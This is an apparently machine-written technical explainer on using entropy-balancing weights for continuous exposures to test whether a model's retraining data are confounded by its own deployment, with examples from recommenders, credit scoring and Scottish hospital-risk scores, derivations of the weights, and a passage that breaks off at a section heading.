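# Entropy-balancing weights for continuous exposures as a check on whether a model's training data are confounded by its own deployment

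## What does it mean for training data to be confounded by the deployed model?

Organisations often retrain machine-learning models on data that an earlier version of the model helped to produce. A recommender system learns from clicks on items that a previous recommender displayed, and a credit-scoring model learns from the repayments of people whom a previous model approved. One way such data can mislead is through confounding, a distortion of the relation between two quantities by something that influences both. Entropy-balancing weights are one statistical tool for addressing confounding. They count some records more heavily than others so that the measured background variables no longer vary with the quantity whose effect is being studied, while staying as close to equal weights as possible. Versions exist for continuous quantities, such as a score, a dose or the length of a reply. Researchers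 have studied both the weights and the problems with data from deployed models, but using the weights to test such data is largely a proposal.

### A recommender that trained on its own choices

Pinterest is a website where people save images, called pins. Its Related Pins system recommends more pins to someone who is looking at one. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system developed over three years. For each request, the system narrowed billions of pins to roughly 1,000 candidates, and in later versions a learned model ranked them. The engineers trained the first ranker on logs from before any ranker existed, when the candidate generator alone set the order. That ranker raised users' propensity to save and click results by over 30%.

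Then progress stopped. Over the following months, the training data reflected engagement only with pins that the ranker had already placed high. When the engineers trained a new model with the same features on these newer logs, it could not beat the model in service. They suspected that the pins in the training data no longer resembled the pins that a ranker has to sort. So for a small percentage of traffic, they showed a random sample of candidates in random order. These unranked results were worse, so each user saw them on only a small share of queries. Models trained on data from this traffic performed better than models trained on the ordinary logs, despite having far less data.

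Liu and colleagues gave no figures for the comparison, which comes from an engineering account rather than a controlled study. They also did not mention confounding. A ranker that learns only from what an earlier ranker displayed can go wrong in several ways, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### Exposure, covariates and potential outcomes

A deployment log is the record of what a deployed model saw, what it did and what followed. Each entry concerns one case, which at Pinterest means one pin offered to one user in answer to one query. The covariates, written X, are facts about the case that hold before the model acts, such as the topic of the pin or the user's language. The exposure, written A, is the feature of the model's behaviour whose effect is in question. Here it could be the height at which the pin appeared, or the score that the ranker gave it. The outcome, Y,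 is whether the user saved the pin. The deployment policy is the rule, fixed or random, that turns the model's inputs into behaviour. (Researchers who evaluate new policies on old logs call it the logging policy.)

Each case has a potential outcome Y(a) for every exposure level a, which is the outcome it would have had at that level. The log contains only the outcome for the level the case received. The dose-response curve, E[Y(a)], is the average of Y(a) over all cases as a function of a. Questions about this curve are counterfactual, and people have long used deployment logs to study such questions. For example, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), written with online advertising in mind, addressed how a system would have performed during data collection under interventions that nobody had made.

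The raw log gives a different curve, E[Y | A = a], the average outcome among the cases that received a. The two curves can differ widely, as an invented example with two exposure levels shows. Suppose that half of all candidate pins are relevant to the query. Users save a relevant pin 10% of the time when it is at the top of the page and 6% of the time when it is lower down. For an irrelevant pin, the rates are 2% and 1%. If every pin were at the top, users would save 6% of them, and if every pin were lower down, 3.5%. Those two numbers are the dose-response curve. Now suppose a ranker places 90% of the relevant pins at the top and only 10% of the irrelevant ones. In the log, users saved 9.2% of the top pins and 1.5% of the lower ones. Someone who read the log without knowing which pins were relevant would conclude that a top position multiplies saves by about six, when the true figure is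 about 1.7.

Relevance influences both the position and the saving, so relevance is the confounder. Anyone who has recorded it can repair the estimate by comparing top and low pins of the same kind and then averaging over the kinds in their true proportions:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

An analyst can get the same result with weights. Among the top pins, relevant ones outnumber irrelevant ones nine to one, so counting each irrelevant pin nine times as heavily restores the balance. Both methods work only if X contains everything that influences both exposure and outcome, and if there is overlap, which means that every kind of case could have received every exposure level in question. If the ranker had put all relevant pins at the top and all irrelevant ones below, the log would contain no irrelevant pins at the top to weight.

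Liu and colleagues at Pinterest faced a similar problem when they tried to learn which results users liked. Raw click rates fell steeply from the first rank down, so they divided each pin's clicks by the number expected at the positions where it had appeared. They calculated that number from the average click rate at each rank across all pins. If better pins tend to rank higher, that average reflects the pins' quality as well as their position, and the division gives high-ranked pins too little credit. Liu and colleagues do not raise this point, but it follows from how they defined the ratio.

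### Selection, confounding and performativity

Research on recommenders has used the word confounding broadly. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) applied it to any platform that models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations, and pointed out that tests on such data favour new systems that resemble the old one. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) treated the deployed model itself as the confounder. Causal inference uses the word more strictly. A confounder must vary between cases, so a single fixed model cannot be one. The confounders are the model's input features, which influence the exposure through the model.

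The broad usage also conflates three different problems, all of which a lender's model can cause with a single applicant. The first is selection, because the model decides whether the applicant gets a loan and therefore whether anyone will observe repayment. The second is confounding. Among people who do get a loan, the model assigns higher interest rates to riskier people, so the rate is associated with default even before it has had any effect. The third is performativity, which means that acting on a prediction changes the outcome the model predicted. Here, a higher rate is harder to pay and so causes some defaults itself. Confounding and performativity both contribute to the association between high rates and defaults in the log, but a dose-response curve for the interest rate should include only the defaults that higher rates cause.

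Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw part of this distinction by classifying loops according to which part of a decision system the decision affects. In one loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training data. Hiring software learns only about the candidates the firm hired, and predictive policing registers crime only where police patrol. In another, the decision alters the outcome before anyone records it, as an interest rate can. A third loop acts earlier, by changing who uses the system. A speech-recognition product that serves non-native speakers badly drives them away, and then collects recordings mainly from native speakers.

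Reweighting on covariates corrects for confounding to the extent that X is complete and overlap holds. It corrects for selection only partly, and this requires different weights, which compare the covariates of all applicants with those of accepted applicants. An analyst therefore needs the covariates of rejected applicants too. Weights that balance an exposure among the recorded cases do not correct for selection. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured how much selection matters, using a sample of loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random. In a simulation they ran first, a scorecard appeared to let through 1.4% bad loans when tested on previously accepted applicants, but let through about 21% when tested on applicants at large. On the real data, reweighting the accepted applicants before training lowered the share of bad loans from 23.9% to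 23.5%, while a method that guessed labels for some of the rejected applicants lowered it to 22.1%. For estimating a scorecard's future performance, reweighting did no better on average than ignoring the rejected applicants.

The modest gain is expected, because selection weights assume that the decision to accept depended only on recorded attributes. Even when that is true, weighting cannot correct for regions where the lender rejected everyone. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, no accepted applicants had values in a wide range of one feature, and most of the population lay in that range.

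### When a prediction changes the outcome

Of the three, performativity is the hardest to handle with weights, because reweighting doesn't change recorded outcomes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, study software that warns of a bad outcome so that someone can prevent it. Such software should predict the risk in the absence of a warning. They define performative bias as the difference between E[Y | X] with the system in use and E[Y | X] without it, and illustrate it with three rounds of simulated data. In the first round there is no system, and risk rises with X. In the second, a model trained on the first round flags everyone whose predicted risk exceeds one half, and an intervention removes their risk entirely. In the third, a model trained on the second round predicts low risk for people with high values of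 X, so it stops flagging them and the bad outcomes return.

Weights cannot help here because the simulated system warned everyone with high X, leaving no one in that group to show the untreated risk. Boeken and colleagues show that when the deployment can't be randomised, the data do not determine the baseline risk without further assumptions. Their solution requires extra variables that carry all of the system's influence on the outcome and have been measured both with and without the system in use.

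Scotland's health service has faced this problem at national scale. Since 2012/13 it has calculated a monthly score, SPARRA version 3, that estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners can look up the scores and act on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was in use. Suppose a risk factor produced high scores, doctors followed those patients more closely, and fewer of them ended up in hospital as a result. The factor would then look less dangerous in the new training data than it is. If version 4 replaced version 3, patients with the factor would get lower scores and might lose the care that had kept them well. The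 team proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which is slightly less accurate but avoids the more dangerous error of underestimating risk.

Liley and colleagues derived this distortion from the causal structure but did not measure it. Measuring it would have been difficult because doctors all over Scotland had access to the score, which left no unaffected health system for comparison. Weighting would not have solved this problem, because version 3 is a fixed function of a patient's records, so two patients with identical records had identical scores. Data on how doctors responded to the scores are also mostly missing, since prescriptions are the only primary-care data Scotland collects centrally.

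Confounding by the deployed model affects monitoring as well as training. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure remains stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

### What repeated retraining does to a distortion

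In the Scottish case, one model is replaced once, but many systems retrain every week or every day. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses a simple model of how a distortion grows over many rounds. Training starts with examples labelled by people. Each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. A new model then trains on everything collected so far, replaces the old one and labels the next k examples. The experimenters track one statistic of the model's output across rounds, such as the share of people in photographs whom it labels as female.

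The result depends on how faithfully a trained model reproduces that statistic from its own training data. If the model is never off by more than δ, and δ does not grow with the dataset, the total drift from the original human labels stays below δ · (m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. This bound is 5δ when there are four model labels for every human label, and 2δ when there are equal numbers of each.

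One of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people taking part in it. They looked at activities for which about 70% of the images are labelled female. The first model, trained on 20,000 human-labelled images, already predicted female 90% of the time. They then added 5,000 images a round. After 16 rounds, the share of female predictions had reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. The bound was too loose to limit the drift here. With δ at 20 percentage points, it permits a drift of 100 or 40 points, but the share could rise only 30 points above the 70% in the data. In another experiment, on small images, half of which showed dogs, the first model matched its data closely, and the share of dogs in its predictions rose by only 0.8% and 0.3% over 90 rounds.

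Two things in the imSitu figures are easy to miss. Most of the distortion came from the first model, before any feedback: 20 points, against the 5 to 7 that the loop added. And a test for confounding would have found nothing wrong. The procedure draws the images for human labelling and for model labelling from the same distribution, so the covariates are balanced from the start and weights have nothing to correct. The fault lies in the labels. (This is an inference from the set-up. Taori and Hashimoto do not discuss balance.)

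They trace the instability largely to models that always output the most likely label. For example, a dataset might have twice as many nurses as doctors, in photographs that could equally show either. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels every new picture "nurse", while one that draws its answer at random, in proportion to the data, labels two thirds of them "nurse" and so preserves the ratio. Randomness in a model's behaviour also creates overlap.

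Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about loops in which the model's influence is strong. Earlier theory had shown that retraining settles down when a model influences its data only a little. Hardt assumes instead that the average outcome for a case x is α f\*(x) + β h(x). The function f\* is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, for instance the quality of a video. The function h is the prediction of the model in service, and β measures how strongly that prediction moves the outcome. Retraining by least squares, with a penalty λ on large predictions, turns the current model fₜ into

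fₜ₊₁ = (α f\* + β fₜ) / (1 + λ)

Each round multiplies the distance to the final state by β/(1 + λ). The final state is a multiple of f\*, so it does not depend on the starting model. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on where the platform displayed an item and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. This can be slow. If α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and the penalty is zero, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error. When β exceeds 1, the loop diverges without a penalty. A large enough penalty makes it converge, as does rescaling the model to a fixed size before each deployment, which works for any positive β. The loop preserves the direction of the signal, meaning the order in which it ranks the items, but not its absolute values.

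If conditions stay constant, a firm that keeps its old models can compute their influence, β, without balancing weights, using only how the predictions changed over two successive rounds of retraining. If the environment changes between rounds, the calculation no longer isolates β.

The ranking is safe only if the model's influence is about equally strong for every item. Hardt also lets β differ between items, in which case the final prediction for an item is its stable signal divided by 1 + λ − β(x). With no penalty, if two videos have signals of 1 and 0.8 and influences of 0.5 and 0.8, the predictions settle at 2 for the better video and 4 for the worse one. The theorems also assume that data are unlimited and that deployment may make some kinds of case rare but never removes any entirely. At Pinterest, the pins that the ranker placed low had almost disappeared from the training data, so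 the case that opened this subject falls outside the theory.

The disagreement with Taori and Hashimoto is smaller than it looks. Hardt extends the analysis to language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text, and finds that a fixed share of fresh real data is enough to return the loop to the real distribution. That analysis assumes each model reproduces its training data exactly, which makes Taori and Hashimoto's δ zero, and their analysis also rules out drift when δ is zero.

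### When the assigner is a program

In an ordinary observational study, people assign the exposure. A doctor picks a dose after looking at the patient, and part of what the doctor noticed never enters the record, so critics can always point to an unmeasured confounder. A deployed model uses only its inputs, and its operator can log all of them. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that everything that leads to a recommendation is known, so unobserved confounding should in principle be impossible.

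They then show how ordinary engineering can reintroduce confounding, using an example with two user features, x₁ and x₂, that runs over several days. At first the system recommends at random. The team trains a model on x₁ alone and deploys it, which causes no confounding because x₂ has not influenced any recommendation. Next they add x₂, and results improve. But x₂ proves costly to maintain, so they go back to training on x₁ alone, using the latest log. In that log, x₂ influenced both which item each user saw and whether they clicked, and the new model ignores it. In simulations with 400,000 samples, the click rate dropped on the day the team deployed that model. It recovered a day later because each model trained only on the previous day's log, which by then came from a policy that didn't use x₂. When two versions of the system run side by side in an A/B test and train on a common log, the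 confounding harms the simpler version for as long as the test runs.

Credit scoring has the same weakness. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders who lose access to a feature that an earlier scorecard used, for example after a change in privacy law, and staff who overrule the scorecard because of information it lacks, such as a court judgment against the applicant. Once people can overrule the program, or decide for themselves how to respond to its score as Scottish doctors do, they again make part of the assignment, and the log no longer covers all of it. Confounding is fully measurable only where the exposure is the program's own behaviour and the log keeps every input the program used at the time.

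The same program can also remove the other condition, overlap. Doctors provide overlap when they prescribe different doses to similar patients. A deterministic policy always assigns the same exposure to the same input. Its log may record exactly why each case received its exposure, but it contains no evidence of what a different exposure would have done to a case with the same inputs, so the dose-response curve can't be identified however long the log grows. The policies that Merkov and colleagues simulated avoid this by choosing at random among all ten items in a small fraction ε of cases, so that every item keeps a probability of at least ε/10 for every user. Pinterest obtained its overlap from a separate stream of traffic. Without that stream, the engineers would have known every feature that had pushed a pin down the page but would have had almost no record of how users respond to such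 a pin near the top.

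## How do entropy-balancing weights separate covariates from a continuous exposure?

If a deployment log contains overlap, weights can use it. When the exposure was one of two positions on a page, counting the under-represented kind of pin more heavily at each position was enough. But a continuous exposure, such as a score or the length of a reply, takes a different value in nearly every record, so there are no groups of records with the same exposure to compare. The weights must therefore come either from an estimated density or from a method that doesn't need one.

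### The stabilised weight

Let p(a) be the density of the exposure across the whole log, and p(a | x) its density among cases with covariates x. The value of p(a | x) at the exposure a case actually received is the generalized propensity score, the continuous counterpart of the probability of treatment. The stabilised weight is the ratio of the two densities:

w(a, x) = p(a) / p(a | x)

A record counts for more than 1 if its exposure was less likely for a case of its kind than for cases in general, and for less than 1 if it was more likely. Exposure and covariates have the joint density p(a | x) · p(x) in the log, so in the weighted log they have the density

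w(a, x) · p(a | x) · p(x) = p(a) · p(x)

This is the product of the separate densities of A and X, so after weighting the two are independent and each keeps its original distribution. The earlier example of relevant and irrelevant pins follows the same formula. Half of all pins were at the top, so a relevant pin there gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, nine times as much.

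Once A and X are independent, the weighted average outcome at each exposure level traces the dose-response curve. According to Vegetabile, Griffin and colleagues (2020) in *Nonparametric Estimation of Population Average Dose-Response Curves using Entropy Balancing Weights*, this requires overlap, complete covariates, and no effect of one case's exposure on other cases' outcomes. The last condition is doubtful for a recommender, because pins on the same page compete for the same user's attention.

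Estimating p(a | x) is the fragile step. The weight depends on the whole distribution of the exposure for each kind of case, so a regression that predicts only the average isn't enough. The standard approach also assumes that the exposure is normally distributed around its predicted value. Tübbicke (2021), in *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments*, warns that this assumption is likely to be wrong in practice and can cause serious bias. Errors in the weights are worst for unusual exposures, where the weight divides by a small number. Even if the errors around the predicted exposure are normal, estimating their standard deviation 20% too low gives a record three true standard deviations from its predicted exposure about ten times the weight it should have.

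*End-to-End Balancing for Causal Continuous Treatment-Effect Estimation* (Bahadori, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Heckerman, 2021) points out that even weights built from correct densities balance the covariates only in expectation, so some imbalance remains by chance in any particular dataset. If a deployed model draws its behaviour from a known distribution and logs the density each time, its operator does not have to estimate that density, but the chance imbalance remains.

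### From two groups to a continuous exposure

Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, proposed a way around the density for binary treatments, where each case either gets the treatment or doesn't. The usual practice was to estimate the probability of treatment, compute weights from it and check whether the covariates balanced. If they did not, researchers changed the model and tried again, a cycle that, according to Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, had no guarantee of ever succeeding. Entropy balancing makes balance a requirement from the start. To estimate the effect on the treated, it reweights the untreated cases until their covariate means match those of the treated cases exactly. The analyst can ask for matching variances and other moments as well. (A moment is the average of a power of a variable, such as X or X².)

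Many sets of weights will usually do this. Entropy balancing picks the set with the lowest relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is a base weight, normally 1/N for each of N records. The sum is zero when every weight equals its base weight, and it grows as the weights move away from that. Base weights can also carry information the analyst already has. *Beyond the Null Effect*, a 2026 study of teacher-child interaction in the American preschool programme Early Head Start, mentions survey design weights as one option. For a deployment log, an operator could use the stabilised weights implied by the logged densities, so that balancing would only have to correct what chance had left over. (This use is an inference.)

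Because a continuous exposure has no untreated group whose means could be matched, Tübbicke and, at the same time, Vegetabile and colleagues required zero covariance between the exposure (A) and the covariates (X). They reasoned that if the correct stabilised weights make A and X independent and leave their separate distributions unchanged, then weighting must make every covariance between them zero and preserve every mean and variance. An analyst can therefore search for weights with these properties without estimating a density. However, other weights can have the same properties without making A and X independent.

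To write the problem out, let c₁(X), …, c_K(X) be the covariate terms to balance, which may include squares or products of the original covariates. A tilde marks a quantity from which its mean in the unweighted log has been subtracted. The task is to minimise Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ / qᵢ) subject to these constraints:

- Σᵢ wᵢ Ãᵢ c̃ₖ(Xᵢ) = 0 for every k, so that the exposure has no covariance with any term;
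- Σᵢ wᵢ Ãᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ c̃ₖ(Xᵢ) = 0 for every k, so that the means stay where they were;
- Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ > 0.

Preserving a variable's variance requires one more constraint of the second kind, on the square of the variable. None of the constraints use the outcome Y, so an analyst can choose the weights before looking at any results.

### Solving for the weights

As it stands, the problem has one unknown per record, which could mean millions. The method of Lagrange multipliers shrinks it to one unknown per constraint. Collect the centred terms for record i in a vector gᵢ, consisting of Ãᵢ, each c̃ₖ(Xᵢ) and each product Ãᵢ c̃ₖ(Xᵢ). The first two sets of constraints then become Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ = 0. Give them a vector of multipliers γ, and give the requirement that the weights sum to one a multiplier μ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

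log(wᵢ / qᵢ) + 1 + γ·gᵢ + μ = 0

Solving for wᵢ and choosing μ so that the weights sum to one gives

wᵢ = qᵢ exp(−γ·gᵢ) / Z(γ), where Z(γ) = Σⱼ qⱼ exp(−γ·gⱼ)

An exponential is always positive, so these weights satisfy the positivity constraint automatically. Substituting them into the original problem gives its dual, which is to minimise log Z(γ) over γ. The derivative of log Z(γ) is −Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ, which is zero exactly when the weighted log is balanced. The function is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. If no balanced term is a linear combination of the others, there is at most one solution.

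Balancing K terms against the exposure requires 2K + 1 multipliers. Tübbicke applied the method to 9,408 current and former smokers with 25 covariate terms, so the computation solved for 51 multipliers instead of 9,408 weights, and it took less than a second. Standard software uses quasi-Newton algorithms, which estimate a function's curvature from its slope at successive points. Vegetabile and colleagues use L-BFGS-B, and *Entropy Balancing*, a manual page for the R package WeightIt, describes a closely related algorithm.

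The balancing problem has no solution if the vectors gᵢ all lie strictly to one side of a plane through the origin. The weights are positive and sum to one, so Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ is an average of these vectors and can't be zero if they all lie on the same side. Zhao and Percival give the corresponding condition for binary treatments, and show that when there is overlap, the probability that a solution exists approaches 1 as the sample grows. With a continuous exposure, the simplest case without a solution is an exposure identical to one of the covariates. The product of the two centred variables is then a square, and a sum of squares with positive weights is positive unless every square is zero.

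In an infeasible problem, log Z(γ) has no minimum, so the multipliers keep growing and the weight concentrates on a few records. Vegetabile and colleagues cap the multipliers, for instance at −100 and 100, so that their program always returns a result. An analyst who uses it should therefore check for multipliers at the cap and correlations that remain after weighting. Tübbicke (2023), in *ebct*, a guide to a Stata command, lists gaps in the range of the exposure, extreme skew, and covariates that nearly duplicate one another as common causes of numerical trouble. Taking the logarithm of the exposure, restricting the sample, or dropping terms may help.

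Another option is to accept approximate balance. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) presents a version of entropy balancing in which each imbalance need only be smaller than a chosen tolerance. In the dual problem, this adds a penalty on the absolute size of the multipliers. Some confounding may then remain, up to the limits the analyst has set.

Sometimes a solution exists but gives a few records very large weights. For this case, Tübbicke relays Hainmueller's suggestion to cap the largest weights and then rerun the algorithm with the trimmed weights as base weights. For continuous exposures, Tübbicke proposes a cap of 1–2% of the total weight, so that no single record can change the dose-response curve much.

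### Zero correlation is not independence

Suppose a model gives short, medium and long replies equally often, coded −1, 0 and 1. Hard questions tend to get either a short reply, because the model stops early, or a long one, because it reasons at length. Hard questions account for 80% of the short replies, 20% of the medium ones and 80% of the long ones. Users are satisfied with 50% of replies to hard questions and 90% of replies to easy ones, whatever the length. The log therefore shows satisfaction of 58% for short replies, 82% for medium ones and 58% for long ones. Medium replies look much better, although length has no effect. If replies of every length had the log's overall mix of hard and easy questions, satisfaction would be 66% at each length.

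Difficulty strongly confounds this log, but its correlation with reply length is exactly zero because the contributions of short and long replies cancel. Equal weights already satisfy every constraint listed so far, so entropy balancing returns them and leaves the confounding uncorrected.

Tübbicke addresses this by also decorrelating powers of the exposure from the covariates, up to a power p that the analyst chooses. Setting p = 2 requires zero covariance between A² and each covariate term, and preserves the mean of A². In the example, A² is 1 for short and long replies and 0 for medium ones, so the new constraint targets the pattern that the old one left in place. Relative to an average weight of 1, hard questions with short or long replies get a weight of 0.75 and easy ones get 2. Among medium replies, hard questions get a weight of 3 and easy ones get 0.5. At every length, hard questions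 then make up 60% of the weighted records and satisfaction is 66%.

Two powers of the exposure are enough when it has three levels. For a continuous exposure, no finite number guarantees independence, and each added power only brings the weighted log closer to it. Vegetabile and colleagues instead use powers of the covariate, decorrelating A from X, X² and X³. This handles a policy whose average exposure is a curved function of a covariate, but it wouldn't have helped in the example, where difficulty takes only the values 0 and 1 and so equals its own square and cube.

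Every added constraint makes the weights more uneven. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 as the weight concentrates on a single record. In the reply-length example, it is two thirds of N. In one simulation by Vegetabile and colleagues with 1,000 records, it fell from 737 when they balanced one moment to 385 when they balanced four. It falls only slightly when the covariates are already weakly correlated with the exposure. They also studied more than 2,200 adolescents in treatment for substance use, where the exposure was the number of therapy sessions and no covariate's correlation with it exceeded 0.09 in absolute value. Balancing three moments left an effective sample of 2,064. They regard an effective sample below about 100 as a sign of low statistical power.

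They advise balancing two or three moments of continuous variables and one of binary variables. They argue that if a fourth or higher power of a covariate still had a strong relationship with the exposure, overlap would probably have failed anyway. WeightIt has separate settings for how many moments the weights decorrelate from the exposure and how many they only preserve, and its documentation repeats a recommendation to preserve three even when decorrelating fewer.

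Tübbicke prefers to use the data to choose p. After weighting, the analyst treats each covariate as if it were the outcome and estimates its dose-response curve. The exposure cannot affect a covariate that was fixed beforehand, so the curve should be flat. If it isn't, the analyst raises p and tries again.

Tübbicke's guide to *ebct* gives an example using data on 198 winners of a Massachusetts lottery, with the logarithm of the prize as the exposure. The lottery assigned prizes at random, but not everyone answered the survey. Among those who did, 13 covariates together explained 18% of the variance in the log prize. Balancing with p = 1 reduced this to zero in four iterations. The largest weight was 1.5% of the total, about three times an equal share.

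Weighting left much of the nonlinear dependence in place. A fourth-degree polynomial in the log prize explained 6.9% of the variance in the year of winning before weighting and 5.9% afterwards. For the winner's sex, the figure fell from 8.4% to 4.1%. Tübbicke still kept p at 1, judging that the sample was probably too small for the extra variance a higher p would add. Sample size will seldom be a constraint with large deployment logs, though they may have many more covariates to balance.

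### A worked example with normal variables

The effect of preserving variances is easiest to see when A and X are jointly normal, because the weights then have simple formulas. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r between them. (What follows is a direct calculation from the definitions above.) The joint density in the log is proportional to

exp(−(a² − 2r·a·x + x²) / (2(1 − r²)))

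Suppose the analyst fixes only the means and the covariance. The general solution allows the log-weight to contain a, x and a·x, and by symmetry the multipliers on a and x alone are zero. The weights are therefore proportional to exp(−λ·a·x) for some λ. Multiplying the density by this weight cancels its cross term when λ = r/(1 − r²), so the weights are proportional to

exp(−r·a·x / (1 − r²))

The weighted density is then proportional to exp(−(a² + x²) / (2(1 − r²))). This is the density of two independent normal variables, so here removing the covariance also makes A and X independent. But both variances shrink from 1 to 1 − r². When r is positive, removing the covariance with the smallest change to the weights means down-weighting records in which A and X are both far above or both far below average, so extreme values count for less.

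The effective sample size is N times the square of the average weight, divided by the average squared weight. The weight exp(−r·a·x/(1 − r²)) has average √(1 − r²) over the log. Squaring the weight doubles the exponent, and multiplying the log's density by the squared weight gives the same density with correlation −r. That density integrates to 1, so the average squared weight is 1. The effective sample size is therefore N(1 − r²).

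Now suppose the analyst preserves the variances too, so that the log-weight may also contain a² and x². For these variables, the stabilised weight is

p(a) / p(a | x) = √(1 − r²) · exp((r²(a² + x²) − 2r·a·x) / (2(1 − r²)))

The logarithm of the stabilised weight contains only a constant, a², x² and a·x, which is the form the solution must take, and the weight satisfies all the constraints. Since the problem has only one solution, the entropy-balancing weights are now exactly the stabilised weights, and balancing further moments would not change them. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is (1 − r²)/√(1 − 4r²), so the effective sample size is N·√(1 − 4r²)/(1 − r²). This formula holds only when |r| < 1/2.

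At r = 0.4, the two sets of weights compare as follows. The individual weights are relative to an average of 1.

| | Means and covariance fixed | Variances fixed too |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A and of X after weighting | 0.84 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 84% of N | 71% of N |
| Weight of a record at a = 0, x = 0 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Weight of a record at a = 2, x = 2 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Weight of a record at a = 2, x = −2 | 7.3 | 13.2 |

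The weights in the first column give a larger effective sample, but they also reduce the variances of A and X. The smaller variance of A is mostly harmless, since it only leaves fewer effective records for estimating the ends of the dose-response curve. The smaller variance of X changes the population that the curve describes, because typical cases count for more and unusual ones for less. The curve stays the same if the outcome is linear in X and the exposure has the same effect for everyone. But if the effect of the exposure is proportional to X², say because a longer reply matters most for very unusual questions, these weights understate the average effect by 16%.

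With several jointly normal covariates, the first formula still holds if we replace r² with R², the share of the exposure's variance that a linear regression on the covariates explains. It also seems to be a fair guide when the variables aren't normal. In the simulation by Vegetabile and colleagues, the exposure was strongly skewed and the covariates explained about 24% of its variance. The formula gives an effective sample of about 760 out of 1,000 with one moment balanced, close to the actual 737.

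### Consistency and double robustness

Zhao and Percival prove that entropy balancing for binary treatments is doubly robust. Its estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as the data grow, if either the log-odds of treatment or the average outcome without treatment is a linear function of the balanced terms. This holds even though the method does not explicitly fit a model of either one.

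The proof has two halves. If the average untreated outcome is a linear function of the balanced terms, matching the averages of those terms also matches the average of that function, whatever else the weights do. If the log-odds of treatment are linear in those terms, the true weights have the same exponential form as the entropy-balancing weights, so solving the dual problem in effect amounts to estimating a logistic regression, though not by maximum likelihood. The theorem concerns the average effect on the treated and assumes overlap and no unmeasured confounding. When both models are right and the average treated outcome is also linear in the balanced terms, the estimate attains the lowest variance possible in large samples.

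*Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025), on clinical trials that borrow their control group from elsewhere, uses the more cautious term "linear double robustness" and says that more ambitious balancing strategies are often infeasible.

Judging from the constraints, parts of the argument carry over to continuous exposures. Suppose the average outcome is a polynomial in A of degree p or less, plus a linear function of the balanced covariate terms. Weights that decorrelate the first p powers of A from those terms also decorrelate those powers from the covariates' contribution to the outcome. A weighted regression of the outcome on the same powers therefore recovers the polynomial. If the effect of the exposure varies with the covariates, the weights must also balance further powers for this to work.

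If the logarithm of the stabilised weight is a linear function of the terms in the constraints, the entropy-balancing weights converge to the stabilised weights. The normal example met this condition once the variances were fixed. With several normal covariates, the analyst would have to preserve the means of their products as well as of their squares.

Bahadori and colleagues prove a consistency theorem for continuous exposures but expressly do not attempt to show double robustness. In their theorem, the weights converge on what they call generalised stable weights:

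p̃(a) · p̃(x) / p(a, x)

Here p̃(a) and p̃(x) may be any densities with the right means. In the normal example, where only the means and covariance are fixed, both are normal with variance 1 − r². The theorem therefore guarantees independence, but not that the weighted log still represents the original population.

The guarantee requires three assumptions besides the absence of hidden confounders. The joint density of A and X must be at least some constant c > 0 for every combination of values in their ranges, which is a strict form of overlap. The problem must have a unique solution. The covariate terms must be rich enough that zero covariance with A implies independence, up to an error δ. The weights then differ from their target by at most δ/c, so the guarantee is weak when some combinations are rare.

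Much depends on the assumption about rich terms, and adding covariate terms cannot always satisfy it. Difficulty in the reply-length example has only two values, so every function of it is linear. Length is uncorrelated with all of these functions but still depends on difficulty. Detecting that dependence requires constraints on powers or other functions of A. Bahadori and colleagues note that requiring zero covariance between all suitable functions of A and of X leads back to the stabilised weight.

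*A Unified Framework for Efficient Estimation of General Treatment Models* (2018) takes that approach, using a finite number of balancing equations that grows with the sample. Under its conditions, the estimate is consistent and has the lowest possible large-sample variance. Using the true stabilised weights does not reach this minimum, because it ignores the information in the balancing equations. So even an operator who has logged the exact density of every action a deployed model took can gain precision by estimating the weights from the log.

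## How well do the weights perform, and against what alternatives?

The consistency theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit. Researchers measure how large the errors are in datasets of ordinary size by running simulations, where they know the true dose-response curve because they chose it.

### A simulation with a misleading trend

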